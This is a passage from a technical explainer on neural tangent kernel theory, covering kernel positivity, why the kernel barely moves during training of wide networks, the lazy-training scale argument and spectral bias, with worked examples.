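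Away from the sphere, a bias-free ReLU network of any depth satisfies $f(2x) = 2f(x)$, so it cannot fit arbitrary targets at both $x$ and $2x$. In *The Positivity of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Carvalho, Costa and colleagues (2024) proved that the kernel of a bias-free network is positive definite whenever no two inputs are proportional. Their proof covers any continuous, non-polynomial nonlinearity that is differentiable almost everywhere, and any depth with at least one hidden layer. With biases, the kernel is positive definite for every set of distinct inputs, on or off the sphere. They explain the difference by treating a bias as an extra input coordinate that always equals 1. The inputs $x$ and $2x$ become $(x, 1)$ and $(2x, 1)$, which are not proportional. After rescaling to length one, all inputs lie on an open half-sphere, which contains no opposite pairs. Infinitely many positive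 coefficients are then enough for positive definiteness, whether the powers are even or odd, as a proof in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) illustrates.

Carvalho and colleagues avoid Hermite expansions altogether. For one hidden layer and real inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, they show that a singular Gram matrix would require coefficients $c_i$, not all zero, with

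$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, \sigma(w x_i + b) = 0 \quad \text{for all } w \text{ and } b.$$

Suppose first that $\sigma$ is smooth. Differentiating this identity with respect to $w$ multiplies each term by its input $x_i$, while differentiating with respect to $b$ does not. Subtracting $x_N$ times the $b$-derivative from the $w$-derivative eliminates the last input and leaves an identity of the same form for $\dot\sigma$. After $N - 1$ rounds, only one input is left, and the derivative of $\sigma$ of order $N - 1$ must be zero everywhere, so $\sigma$ would have to be a polynomial. For functions with kinks, such as ReLU, the proof uses finite differences instead of derivatives.

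The kernel is not strictly positive definite when the activation $\sigma$ is a polynomial. For example, if $\sigma(u) = u^2$ and the input $x$ is a single real number, every parameter derivative of a one-hidden-layer network is a polynomial in $x$ of degree at most two. These polynomials form a three-dimensional space, so the Gram matrix of any four inputs is singular at every width.

Depth also matters differently for polynomial nonlinearities. Holzmüller (2025) found in *Beyond ReLU* that the RKHS of the limiting kernel depends on the network's depth when the nonlinearity is polynomial. For a broad class of nonlinearities whose only non-smooth point is at zero, including ReLU variants such as LeakyReLU and ELU, networks of different depths have equivalent RKHSs. The nonlinearity's smoothness at zero determines the space. In the infinite-width limit, adding layers to such a network changes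 the norms of functions, and therefore which ones training favours, but not which functions the space contains.

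## Why does the kernel stay still while a wide network trains?

The limits in the previous section describe the kernel before training starts. The kernel depends on the parameters, so it could change a lot as training changes them. It hardly changes in a wide network, though it triples in the one-neuron model. A model made of many neurons like that one is simple enough to show why.

### Many neurons and one training point

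Take the network

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i w_i x$$

and train it on the single example $x = 1$, $y = 3$. Write $f$ for the prediction at $x = 1$ and $\Theta$ for the kernel value there, which is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i^2 + w_i^2)$. Gradient flow moves the parameters at the speeds

$$\dot a_i = \frac{(3 - f)\, w_i}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \dot w_i = \frac{(3 - f)\, a_i}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

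Differentiating $f$ and $\Theta$ with these speeds gives

$$\dot f = (3 - f)\,\Theta, \qquad \dot\Theta = \frac{4}{n}\,(3 - f)\, f.$$

Dividing the second equation by the first eliminates time and leaves $\Theta\, d\Theta = \frac{4}{n} f\, df$. Integrating both sides from the start of training gives

$$\Theta^2 = \Theta_0^2 + \frac{4\,(f^2 - f_0^2)}{n}.$$

The change in the prediction is the same at every width, but its effect on the squared kernel is divided by $n$. With standard Gaussian starting values, $\Theta_0$ is close to 2 when $n$ is large and $f_0$ is a random number of order one. If $\Theta_0 = 2$ and $f_0 = 0$, the kernel ends at $\sqrt{4 + 36/n}$.

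| Width $n$ | Final kernel value | Increase | Distance moved by the whole parameter vector | Typical change of one parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 216% | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 2.088 | 4.4% | 2.10 | 0.149 |
| 10,000 | 2.0009 | 0.045% | 2.12 | 0.015 |

The last two columns come from solving for the parameters. Let $s(t) = \int_0^t (3 - f)\, dt'$ be the time integral of the residual with its sign reversed. The equations for $\dot a_i$ and $\dot w_i$ imply that each sum $a_i + w_i$ grows by the factor $e^{s/\sqrt{n}}$ and each difference $a_i - w_i$ shrinks by the same factor. By the end of training, $s$ is about 1.5 in a wide network, so a typical parameter moves by about $1.5/\sqrt{n}$, which vanishes as the width grows. The whole parameter vector combines $2n$ such changes, so the distance it travels does not vanish but approaches $1.5\sqrt{2} \approx 2.12$.

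### Why tiny changes add up in the output

The prediction can go from 0 to 3 even though each parameter hardly moves, because many small contributions add up. To first order, $a_i$ changes by $s\, w_i / \sqrt{n}$. The derivative of the output with respect to $a_i$ is $w_i/\sqrt{n}$, so this change adds $s\, w_i^2 / n$ to the output. The change in $w_i$ adds $s\, a_i^2/n$. None of these contributions is negative, so they don't cancel, and their sum is $s\,\Theta_0 = 1.5 \times 2 = 3$.

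The neurons' first-order contributions to the kernel's change do not all have the same sign. Both $a_i^2$ and $w_i^2$ change by $2 s\, a_i w_i / \sqrt{n}$ to first order, and $a_i w_i$ is positive for some neurons and negative for others. The sum of these two changes, averaged over the neurons, is $4 s f_0 / n$, which is zero here because $f_0 = 0$. Only second-order changes remain, and they raise the kernel by about $9/n$.

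The same counting applies to the weights between two hidden layers of width $n$. The output's derivative with respect to each of the $n^2$ weights is of order $1/n$, and each weight moves by an amount of order $1/n$, so together they again change the output by an amount of order one.

As a network gets wider, the value of each hidden neuron changes less during training, and the change shrinks to zero in the infinite-width limit. Jacot and colleagues called this somewhat counterintuitive, since people generally assume that hidden layers learn good representations of the data. Training the lower layers still affects the network's output in this limit, because the tiny changes in many neurons add up.

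### How fast the gradients can turn

For other networks one can rarely solve for the parameters, but a bound on second derivatives does the same job. The kernel is an inner product of gradients, so it changes only if the gradients change. Let $H$ be the Hessian of the network function at a given input, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Suppose that the spectral norm of $H$, the largest factor by which it stretches a vector, is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere within distance $R$ of the starting point. Then no gradient can change by more than $\varepsilon R$ there, and

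$$|\Theta_t(x, x') - \Theta_0(x, x')| \le \varepsilon R\, \big( \|\nabla_\theta f_0(x)\| + \|\nabla_\theta f_0(x')\| + \varepsilon R \big).$$

In the many-neuron example, the only nonzero second derivatives at $x = 1$ are those with respect to $a_i$ and $w_i$ of the same neuron, and each equals $1/\sqrt{n}$. The Hessian's spectral norm is therefore $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the gradient has length $\sqrt{2}$ at every width. For $n = 100$, the inequality bounds the kernel's change by 0.64, about seven times the actual change of 0.088, because it doesn't account for cancellation between neurons.

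Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, explain why the Hessian shrinks with width while the gradient keeps its size. In a network with one hidden layer, a scalar input and fixed output weights $v_i = \pm 1$, changing $w_i$ does not affect the derivative with respect to any other $w_j$. The Hessian is therefore diagonal, with entries

$$\frac{v_i\, \ddot\sigma(w_i x)\, x^2}{\sqrt{n}},$$

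where $\ddot\sigma$ is the second derivative of the nonlinearity. The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, which here is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The squared length of the gradient is instead a sum of $n$ terms of order $1/n$, so it stays at order one.

Deeper networks have Hessians that are not diagonal, but a similar comparison holds. Liu and colleagues study the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the values of the neurons in a hidden layer. They show that its largest entry controls the Hessian and its Euclidean length controls the gradient. They prove that, with a smooth nonlinearity and a linear output layer, the Hessian's norm is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors, throughout a ball of any fixed radius around the starting point. The result also covers convolutional and residual networks, where $n$ is the width of the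 narrowest hidden layer, or its number of channels if it is convolutional.

The argument requires a fixed radius because the total distance the parameters travel cannot shrink to zero. To change the prediction from $f_0(x)$ to $y$, they must travel at least $|f_0(x) - y|$ divided by the largest gradient length along the way. For the example at $n = 10{,}000$, this minimum and the actual distance are both 2.12 to two decimal places.

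The kernel of a nonlinear network still moves a little at any finite width. Liu and colleagues prove that a model's tangent kernel is the same at all parameter values if and only if the model is linear in its parameters, up to a constant term. Saying that the kernel is nearly constant is therefore another way of saying that the model is nearly linear in its parameters.

### The theorem of Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler

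The first proof that the kernel stays constant during training is Theorem 2 in Jacot and colleagues' paper. The theorem holds when the nonlinearity is Lipschitz with a bounded second derivative, the hidden layers go to infinite width one after another, starting with the first, and training lasts for a fixed time $T$.

The remaining condition concerns the total training signal. Let $d_t$ be the function whose values at the training inputs are $-c_i$, the negative derivatives of the loss, and let $\|d_t\|$ be the root mean square of those values. The integral

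$$\int_0^T \|d_t\|\, dt$$

must stay stochastically bounded as the width grows, which means that for any small probability there is a ceiling that the integral exceeds with at most that probability, however wide the network. Under these conditions, the kernel converges to $\Theta_\infty$ uniformly over the whole interval from 0 to $T$. For the squared loss, the condition holds automatically, because $\|d_t\|$ never increases, so the integral is at most $T$ times its initial value.

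The theorem also allows the signal $d_t$ to come from a source other than a fixed cost, such as the second network in a generative adversarial network. The proof needs this generality because a hidden layer receives its training signal from the layers above it.

The argument again goes by induction on depth, splitting each network into a smaller one with outputs $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and a last layer with weights $W_1, \dots, W_n$. With no hidden layer the kernel does not depend on the parameters at all. Backpropagation sends the output $h_i$ the signal $W_i\, \dot\sigma(h_i)\, d_t / \sqrt{n}$. If the total signal reaching the smaller network is bounded, the induction hypothesis fixes that network's kernel at $\Theta_\infty^{(\ell)}$. For a single output, each neuron then obeys two inequalities:

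$$\Big|\frac{dW_i}{dt}\Big| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\, \|\sigma(h_i)\|\, \|d_t\|, \qquad \Big\|\frac{dh_i}{dt}\Big\| \le \frac{C}{\sqrt{n}}\, |W_i|\, \|d_t\|,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $n$.

Each inequality involves the other quantity. A larger weight lets $h_i$ move faster, and a larger $h_i$ lets the weight move faster. Jacot and colleagues therefore track one number, $A(t)$, that adds the initial sizes of the weight and of the neuron's value to bounds on how far they have moved. It satisfies $dA/dt \le C' \|d_t\| A / \sqrt{n}$ for another constant $C'$. Grönwall's lemma states that a quantity whose growth rate is at most $\beta(t)$ times its current value can grow by a factor of at most $e^{\int \beta}$. Hence

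$$A(t) \le A(0)\, \exp\!\Big( \frac{C'}{\sqrt{n}} \int_0^t \|d_s\|\, ds \Big).$$

The integral is bounded, so the exponent shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the changes in the weight and the neuron's value shrink at the same rate. In the many-neuron example, the sums $a_i + w_i$ grow by a factor of exactly $e^{s/\sqrt{n}}$, the most that an inequality of this form allows when its constant is 1.

This layer's contribution to the kernel is an average over its $n$ neurons, so if each term changes by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, the average changes by at most that order. The argument uses the bounded second derivative of $\sigma$, which keeps the change in $\dot\sigma(h_i)$ small when the change in $h_i$ is small. ReLU does not meet this condition, because its derivative jumps from 0 to 1. Jacot and colleagues thought the smoothness assumptions were probably unnecessary, and used ReLU in their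 experiments.

The induction also needs the weight matrices, divided by the square root of the width, to stay bounded during training. The inequality for all layers together has a polynomial in $A$ on the right instead of a multiple of $A$, so a solution can become infinite in finite time. For example, $dA/dt = A^2/\sqrt{n}$ with $A(0) = 1$ blows up at $t = \sqrt{n}$. Making the network wide enough pushes the blow-up past any fixed $T$.

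The theorem keeps $T$ fixed as the width grows, so it does not guarantee anything about training a given network to convergence. It also gives no rate for layers that widen together.

### A loop that closes

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, removed both restrictions for the squared loss. They let all hidden layers have the same width $n$ and assumed that the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting Gram matrix is positive and that the nonlinearity and its derivative are Lipschitz. They compared the network with its linearised version, which starts from the same parameters and trains on the same data. For any input $x$ of length at most one, with probability as close to 1 as desired, there is a constant $C$ such that for all sufficiently large $n$

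$$\sup_{t \ge 0} |f_t(x) - f_t^{\text{lin}}(x)| \le \frac{C}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \sup_{t \ge 0} \|G_t - G_0\| \le \frac{C}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \sup_{t \ge 0} \|\theta_t - \theta_0\| \le C,$$

where $G_t$ is the Gram matrix of the tangent kernel on the training inputs. The bounds hold for all times, and the result also covers finite steps below a threshold. The bound of $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the change in the kernel may not be tight: on a small subset of MNIST, Lee and colleagues measured a decline closer to $1/n$, as in the many-neuron example.

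Proofs of this kind have to deal with an apparent circularity. The errors decay quickly if the kernel stays well conditioned, the parameters move only a bounded distance if the errors decay quickly, and the kernel stays well conditioned if the parameters move only a bounded distance. To see how the loop closes, let $r$ be the list of residuals, $\lambda$ the smallest eigenvalue of $G_0$, and $\Lambda$ an upper bound on the eigenvalues of $G_t$. Suppose that up to some time the smallest eigenvalue of $G_t$ has stayed above $\lambda/2$. The equation $\dot r = -\frac{1}{N} G_t r$ then gives

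$$\|r(t)\| \le \|r(0)\|\, e^{-\lambda t/(2N)}.$$

The speed of the parameters is at most $\sqrt{\Lambda}\, \|r\| / N$. Integrating it over time gives

$$\|\theta_t - \theta_0\| \le \frac{2\sqrt{\Lambda}\, \|r(0)\|}{\lambda},$$

a distance that does not depend on the width or on how long training lasts. Zhao derives the same kind of bound on the length of the path. Within this distance, the Hessian is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $G_t$ differs from $G_0$ by at most a constant over $\sqrt{n}$. If $n$ is large enough, that difference is below $\lambda/4$, and the smallest eigenvalue is still above $3\lambda/4$.

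If the eigenvalue ever fell to $\lambda/2$, there would be a first time when it did. The assumption would hold until then, so by the argument above the eigenvalue would be above $3\lambda/4$ at that time, which is a contradiction. The eigenvalue therefore never falls to $\lambda/2$, and the bounds hold for all time. A similar argument keeps the largest eigenvalue below $\Lambda$.

The gap between the network and its linearised version follows from the same estimates. Let $e$ be the difference between their predictions on the training inputs. It starts at zero and satisfies

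$$\dot e = -\frac{1}{N} G_0\, e - \frac{1}{N} (G_t - G_0)\, r.$$

The first term only shrinks $e$. The second makes $e$ grow, but its total contribution over all time is at most $2\|r(0)\|/\lambda$ times the largest value of $\|G_t - G_0\|$, so $e$ is also of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, by Du, Zhai, Póczos and Singh, gives an early proof of this type for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The classical argument assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the initial Gram matrix is at least some $\rho > 0$. If the matrix stays within $\rho/2$ of its initial value, the errors decay exponentially. Chizat and colleagues note that handling the kinks of ReLU also took a lot of effort in these early proofs.

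The proof requires a very wide network when the kernel's smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ is small. The bound on how far the weights move has $\lambda$ in the denominator, and the resulting kernel change must stay below a fraction of $\lambda$. The required $\sqrt{n}$ therefore grows like $1/\lambda^2$ and the width $n$ like $1/\lambda^4$, so halving $\lambda$ multiplies the width the proof requires by sixteen.

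### A machine-checked proof and the widths it needs

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, gave a proof of this result for networks with one hidden layer that the proof assistant Lean has checked step by step. The network has the usual factor $1/\sqrt{n}$, the training loss is half the sum of squared residuals, and gradient flow trains both the hidden and the output weights, while the biases stay frozen. The hidden neurons start as the twins described earlier, with output weights $+1$ and $-1$, so the initial output is zero. Except with probability at most $\delta$ over the random start, the flow has exactly one solution, and its residuals satisfy

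$$\|r(t)\|^2 \le \|y\|^2\, e^{-\lambda_0 t/2}$$

at all times. Here $\lambda_0$ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the expected initial Gram matrix.

The theorem assumes that $\lambda_0$ is positive and does not prove this for any particular distribution of weights. The nonlinearity must be bounded, with a bounded and Lipschitz derivative. Zhu verified in Lean that the hyperbolic tangent has these properties, but ReLU does not satisfy them. The remaining assumptions are explicit lower bounds on the width.

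Informal accounts often assume that the flow exists and resolve the circularity by appealing briefly to continuity. Zhu had to write that step out as a first-exit argument like the one above. In the version he submitted for review, he assumed the bound on how far each neuron moves, and he proved it in the final version.

One lower bound on the width ensures that the initial Gram matrix is close to its expectation. For 16 training points in 8 dimensions it asks for about $2 \cdot 10^8$ neurons. The other keeps the kernel from drifting too far, and it is much more demanding. With the hyperbolic tangent, inputs of length one and a target vector of length $\sqrt{N}$, Zhu's constants turn it into

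$$\sqrt{n} > \frac{672\, N^2}{\lambda_0^2}.$$

Zhu estimated $\lambda_0$ numerically for random inputs on a sphere and found values between 0.048 and 0.086. With these values, the required width is $2.5 \cdot 10^{15}$ to $5.4 \cdot 10^{15}$ neurons for 16 training points, and $1.0 \cdot 10^{16}$ to $5.5 \cdot 10^{16}$ for 32 points in 16 dimensions. Zhu also tightened the estimate for the first condition, which reduces the width needed for a given accuracy by a factor of 36 to 121 in these examples, but the tighter estimate does not help with the drift.

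No one trains networks that large, so the theorem does not apply directly to any practical network. But the numbers are sufficient conditions, and each step of the proof assumes the worst case. In the many-neuron example, the kernel is already within 5% of its starting value at a width of 100.

The formalisation also forced Zhu to choose a norm for changes in the parameters, which informal proofs tend to leave open. The second-order part of the many-neuron model shows what is at stake. At $x = 1$, changing the parameters by $\Delta a_i$ and $\Delta w_i$ adds a second-order term

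$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta a_i\, \Delta w_i .$$

If the norm is the largest change of any single parameter (the maximum norm), a step of length one can change every parameter by 1, and the term equals $\sqrt{n}$. If the norm is Euclidean, a step of length one makes the term at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. Zhu shows that the Hessian's norm in his network likewise grows like $\sqrt{n}$ in the maximum norm and shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the Euclidean norm. (The first of these calculations is on paper and not in Lean.) A proof that uses a movement bound of order one therefore gives an error of order $\sqrt{n}$ in the maximum norm, which is useless, and of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the Euclidean norm.

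Zhu says that this defeats one method of proof but does not show that linearisation fails. Even that method works if the bound on movement is sharp enough. His theorem bounds the movement of each neuron by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and $\sqrt{n} \cdot (1/\sqrt{n})^2 = 1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof must measure curvature and movement in the same norm.

### Width or scale?

Chizat and colleagues argue that the stability of the kernel has less to do with the number of parameters than with the scale of the model's output. They start by comparing two effects of a small gradient step: the relative decrease in the loss, and the relative change in the derivative $Df$ of the model with respect to its parameters. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially before the derivative has changed much. For the squared loss, the comparison leads to the criterion

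$$\kappa = \|f_0 - y\|\, \frac{\|D^2 f_0\|}{\|D f_0\|^2} \ll 1,$$

where $D^2 f_0$ is the second derivative at the starting point. The criterion is sufficient, and training can also be lazy when $\kappa$ is large.

Multiply the model's output by a scale factor $\alpha$. Both derivatives grow by the factor $\alpha$, but the denominator contains a square, so $\kappa$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\, \|\alpha f_0 - y\|\, \frac{\|D^2 f_0\|}{\|D f_0\|^2}.$$

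If the initial output is zero, this falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$. Any smooth model then enters the lazy regime when $\alpha$ is large, however few parameters it has. Intuitively, when $\alpha$ is large, a small change in the parameters is enough to produce the required change in the output. Chizat and colleagues prove, without assuming a convex loss, that over a fixed time and with the loss divided by $\alpha^2$, the parameters move by order $1/\alpha$ and the output stays within order $1/\alpha$ of the linearised model's output.

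A single neuron is enough to demonstrate the effect. Let $f(x) = \alpha\, a w x$, start from $a = \sqrt{2}$ and $w = 0$, and train on the same example as before. The calculation that gave the kernel of the many-neuron network now gives

$$\Big(\frac{\Theta}{\Theta_0}\Big)^2 = 1 + \frac{f^2}{\alpha^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 10$ the kernel ends 4.4% higher, exactly as it does for 100 neurons. In both models, $\kappa$ is 0.15.

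This agreement is not a coincidence. The many-neuron network is $\sqrt{n}$ times the average of its neurons' outputs, so $\sqrt{n}$ plays the role of $\alpha$. Chizat and colleagues make the point for any network with one hidden layer, written as $\alpha(n)$ times a sum of $n$ smooth, independent random terms with mean zero. The initial output is of order $\sqrt{n}\,\alpha(n)$ because the terms largely cancel. The squared norm of the derivative is of order $n\,\alpha(n)^2$, and the second derivative is at most of order $\alpha(n)$. Inserting these in the criterion gives

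$$\kappa \lesssim \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{n\,\alpha(n)}.$$

With $\alpha(n) = 1/\sqrt{n}$, both terms are $1/\sqrt{n}$, so wide networks meet the criterion. With $\alpha(n) = 1/n$, the second term stays at order one, so the kernel can keep moving at any width.

The choice of initial weights also affects $\kappa$. If a network's output is homogeneous of degree $q$ in its parameters, multiplying all their initial values by $\mu$ has the same effect on $\kappa$ as choosing $\alpha = \mu^q$. Unequal weights can also make the derivative large without increasing the output. The one-neuron model started at $a = 10$, $w = 0.1$, whose kernel barely changed in the earlier example, has $\kappa = 0.02$, compared with $\kappa = 1$ when started at $a = w = 1$.

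Liu and colleagues object that rescaling does not explain why the kernel stays still in the networks that Jacot and colleagues studied. Multiplying the model by $\alpha$ amounts to dividing the targets by $\alpha$. If the initial output is zero, a large $\alpha$ therefore makes $\kappa$ small by shrinking the initial error, measured in the model's own units. In the NTK setting, the initial output is random and of order one, the targets are not rescaled, and the initial error does not shrink. The ratio $\|D^2 f_0\| / \|D f_0\|^2$ shrinks instead, because the Hessian vanishes as the width grows.

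The single neuron shows that the initial output matters. If it starts from $a = w = 1$, its first prediction is $\alpha$, and as $\alpha$ grows, $\kappa$ approaches $\frac{1}{2}$ instead of zero. At $\alpha = 10$, training lowers the prediction from 10 to 3 and the kernel from 200 to 60. A wide random network avoids this problem because its neurons' outputs largely cancel at the start, leaving an output of order one despite the factor $\sqrt{n}$ in front of the average.

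So a model does not need to be wide for its kernel to stay still, and a large scale alone does not guarantee that the kernel will. Liu and colleagues accept that Chizat and colleagues' calculation for networks with one hidden layer does not depend on rescaling. For those networks, the two groups mostly disagree about which factor in $\kappa$ to call the cause.

### Infinite depth at fixed width

Averaging over either the neurons in a layer or the layers themselves can give a constant kernel. In the 2022 paper on deep narrow networks, Lee and colleagues fixed the width at the number of inputs plus the number of outputs plus one, and let the depth $L$ go to infinity. For 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images and ten classes, this width is 795.

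The result depends on a special initialisation of the parameters, all of which are trainable. Identity matrices carry the input from layer to layer, and ReLU leaves it unchanged because the inputs have only positive entries. Other neurons carry the output forward. A large bias keeps them positive, and the last layer subtracts it. The one remaining neuron in each hidden layer starts with random incoming weights, so the whole network contains about $L$ random features. The first layer multiplies the input by a factor $C_L$ that must grow faster than $L^2$, and the learning rate is $1/(L C_L^2)$ to compensate.

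As $L$ grows, the tangent kernel, multiplied by this learning rate, converges for a single output to

$$x \cdot x' + 1 + \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(g(x))\,\sigma(g(x'))\big],$$

where $g$ is a Gaussian process whose covariance is a multiple of $x \cdot x'$ plus a constant. The kernel stays there over any fixed training time if the total training signal is stochastically bounded, the same condition as in Theorem 2. The expectation is an average over the random neurons, one from each layer, in the way that a wide layer averages over its own neurons. The large factor $C_L$ also suggests that scale is at work here, as in Chizat and colleagues' account. Deep networks with the usual random initialisation do not behave like this, and Lee and colleagues cite earlier evidence that they become untrainable at great depth.

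### Wide networks whose kernel moves

Width does not keep the kernel constant in every architecture. Liu and colleagues take a wide network $f$ with a nearly constant kernel and apply one more nonlinear function $\phi$ to its output. By the chain rule, the new kernel is

$$\dot\phi(f_t(x))\; \dot\phi(f_t(x'))\; \Theta_t(x, x').$$

Training has to change $f_t(x)$ by a finite amount, so the factors in front change by a finite amount too, even at infinite width. Suppose that $\phi$ is the logistic function $1/(1 + e^{-u})$ and that training raises its output at $x$ from 0.5 to 0.9. Its derivative falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and the kernel value $\Theta_t(x, x)$ of the full model shrinks by a factor of 7.7 at any large width. (In classification with cross-entropy loss, one can count the logistic function as part of the loss, and the output layer is then linear again.)

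The Hessian's norm also does not shrink with width, because the Hessian gains the term $\ddot\phi(f)\, \nabla_\theta f\, (\nabla_\theta f)^\top$, whose norm is $|\ddot\phi(f)|$ times the squared length of the gradient. Liu and colleagues use this example to argue against the common explanation that the kernel is constant because each parameter moves so little. If both models start from the same parameters and make the same small changes to them, only the kernel of the model without $\phi$ stays constant.

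A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network generally has the same effect, even if that layer is linear. Everything after the narrow layer is a nonlinear function of the few numbers that pass through it, and training changes those numbers by a finite amount, just as it changes the input to $\phi$.

Liu and colleagues construct wide networks with a nonlinear output whose kernels move far from their starting values, and prove that gradient descent still reaches zero training loss. A positive lower bound on the kernel's eigenvalues is enough for that.

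## What does training look like once the kernel is fixed?

With a constant kernel and squared loss, the equation of motion is linear and has an exact solution. Let $G$ be the Gram matrix of the fixed kernel $\Theta$ on the $N$ training inputs, and $r(t)$ the list of residuals. Then

$$\dot r = -\frac{1}{N}\, G\, r, \qquad r(t) = e^{-tG/N}\, r(0).$$

The matrix exponential has the same eigenvectors as $G$. It multiplies an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $e^{-t\lambda/N}$.

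### Predictions at new inputs

For any input $x$, let $k(x)$ be the list of kernel values $\Theta(x, x_i)$. The prediction at $x$ moves at speed $-\frac{1}{N} k(x)^\top r(t)$. Integrating this from time zero gives

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)^\top G^{-1} \big( I - e^{-tG/N} \big) \big( y - f_0(X) \big),$$

where $y$ lists the targets and $f_0(X)$ the initial predictions on the training inputs.

At $t = 0$ the first bracket is zero and the prediction is $f_0(x)$. As $t \to \infty$ the exponential vanishes, provided $G$ is invertible, and

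$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)^\top G^{-1} \big( y - f_0(X) \big).$$

If $x$ is the training input $x_i$, then $k(x)^\top G^{-1}$ has a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so the prediction ends at $y_i$.

Let $v_1, \dots, v_N$ be orthonormal eigenvectors of $G$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$. Each eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue extends to a function of all inputs, $\varphi_j(x) = k(x)^\top v_j / \lambda_j$, whose values on the training inputs are the entries of $v_j$. The solution becomes

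$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_j \big( 1 - e^{-t\lambda_j/N} \big)\, c_j\, \varphi_j(x), \qquad c_j = v_j^\top \big( y - f_0(X) \big).$$

Jacot and colleagues identify the functions $\varphi_j$ as the kernel principal components of the data. Each component of the error decays independently at rate $\lambda_j/N$. A component with eigenvalue zero drops out of the sum, because $k(x)^\top v_j$ is then zero at every input.

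### Two training points

As an example, suppose an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases is trained on two inputs of length one, 60 degrees apart. The kernel matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.471 off it. The targets are 1 and 0, and the network starts from $f_0 = 0$.

The eigenvectors of $G$ are the shared direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the difference direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalues 1.471 and 0.529. Dividing by $N = 2$ gives decay rates of 0.736 and 0.264. The targets are half of $(1, 1)$ plus half of $(1, -1)$, so

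$$f_t(x_1) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big( e^{-0.736t} + e^{-0.264t} \big), \qquad f_t(x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big( e^{-0.264t} - e^{-0.736t} \big).$$

| Time | Shared error left | Difference error left | Prediction at $x_1$ (target 1) | Prediction at $x_2$ (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 48% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 23% | 59% | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 3% | 27% | 0.85 | 0.12 |
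| 10 | 0.1% | 7% | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The prediction at $x_2$ starts at the correct value, zero, but rises to 0.18 at about $t = 2.2$ before returning to zero. Both predictions rise at first because the network fits the average of the two targets, one half, faster than it fits the difference between them.

An input halfway between the two training inputs has the same kernel value, 0.801, with each, so the error in the difference direction does not affect its prediction. That prediction is $0.545\,(1 - e^{-0.736t})$, which reaches 97% of its final value by $t = 5$, when more than a quarter of the error in the difference direction remains.

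### Which errors disappear first

With more points the pattern becomes clearer. On the regular hexagon from the discussion of biases, the same kernel has waves around the circle as its eigenvectors:

| Pattern of errors around the hexagon | Eigenvalue of $G$ | Decay rate | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.885 | 0.314 | 2.2 |
| One wave | 1.500 | 0.250 | 2.8 |
| Two waves | 0.558 | 0.093 | 7.5 |
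| Alternating signs | 0 | 0 | never |

Smoother patterns in the error disappear faster, a tendency researchers call spectral bias. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), two groups first observed it in trained networks at about the same time, and an explanation based on the tangent kernel came later. That explanation is simplest when the kernel depends only on the relative position of two inputs and the data are uniform, because the eigenfunctions are then Fourier waves. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) reports that the eigenvalues of high-frequency components can be polynomially or even exponentially smaller than the leading ones, and predicts a stronger bias for smooth nonlinearities.

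Eigenvalues can differ widely on real data. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues, divided by $N$, were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The leading component is almost constant across the images. An error along it halves in about 15 units of time, while an error along the next component takes about 640. Increasing the bias strength from 0.1 to 1.0 made the gap between these two components about ten times larger, because biases add a constant to the kernel.

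How quickly the loss falls also depends on the targets, since

$$C(f_t) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_j c_j^2\, e^{-2t\lambda_j/N}.$$

RBC Borealis uses this formula in a tutorial to explain why networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones. In an experiment by Arora and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the true labels had most of their weight on eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Random labels had about the same weight on every eigenvector, including those along which training is slow.

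Networks tend to learn smooth functions first, but not always, because the eigenvectors depend partly on the data. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) describes the bias as one towards the principal modes of the dataset, and gives an example in which these modes are not smooth. The inputs are random waves of a single real variable, with frequencies scattered around a value $\mu$. A very deep network in the linearised regime learns low frequencies first if $\mu$ is zero, but otherwise learns frequencies close to $\mu$ before lower ones.

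*The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for neural operators, which map one function to another. Errors with more high-frequency content decayed more slowly, but only to the extent that the training data contained too little of those frequencies.

### Stopping early

If the targets contain noise, training eventually fits the noise too. Suppose that the error component $c_j$ consists of a true signal $b_j$ plus noise of variance $s^2$, the same in every direction. At time $t$ the expected squared distance from the true value in direction $j$ is

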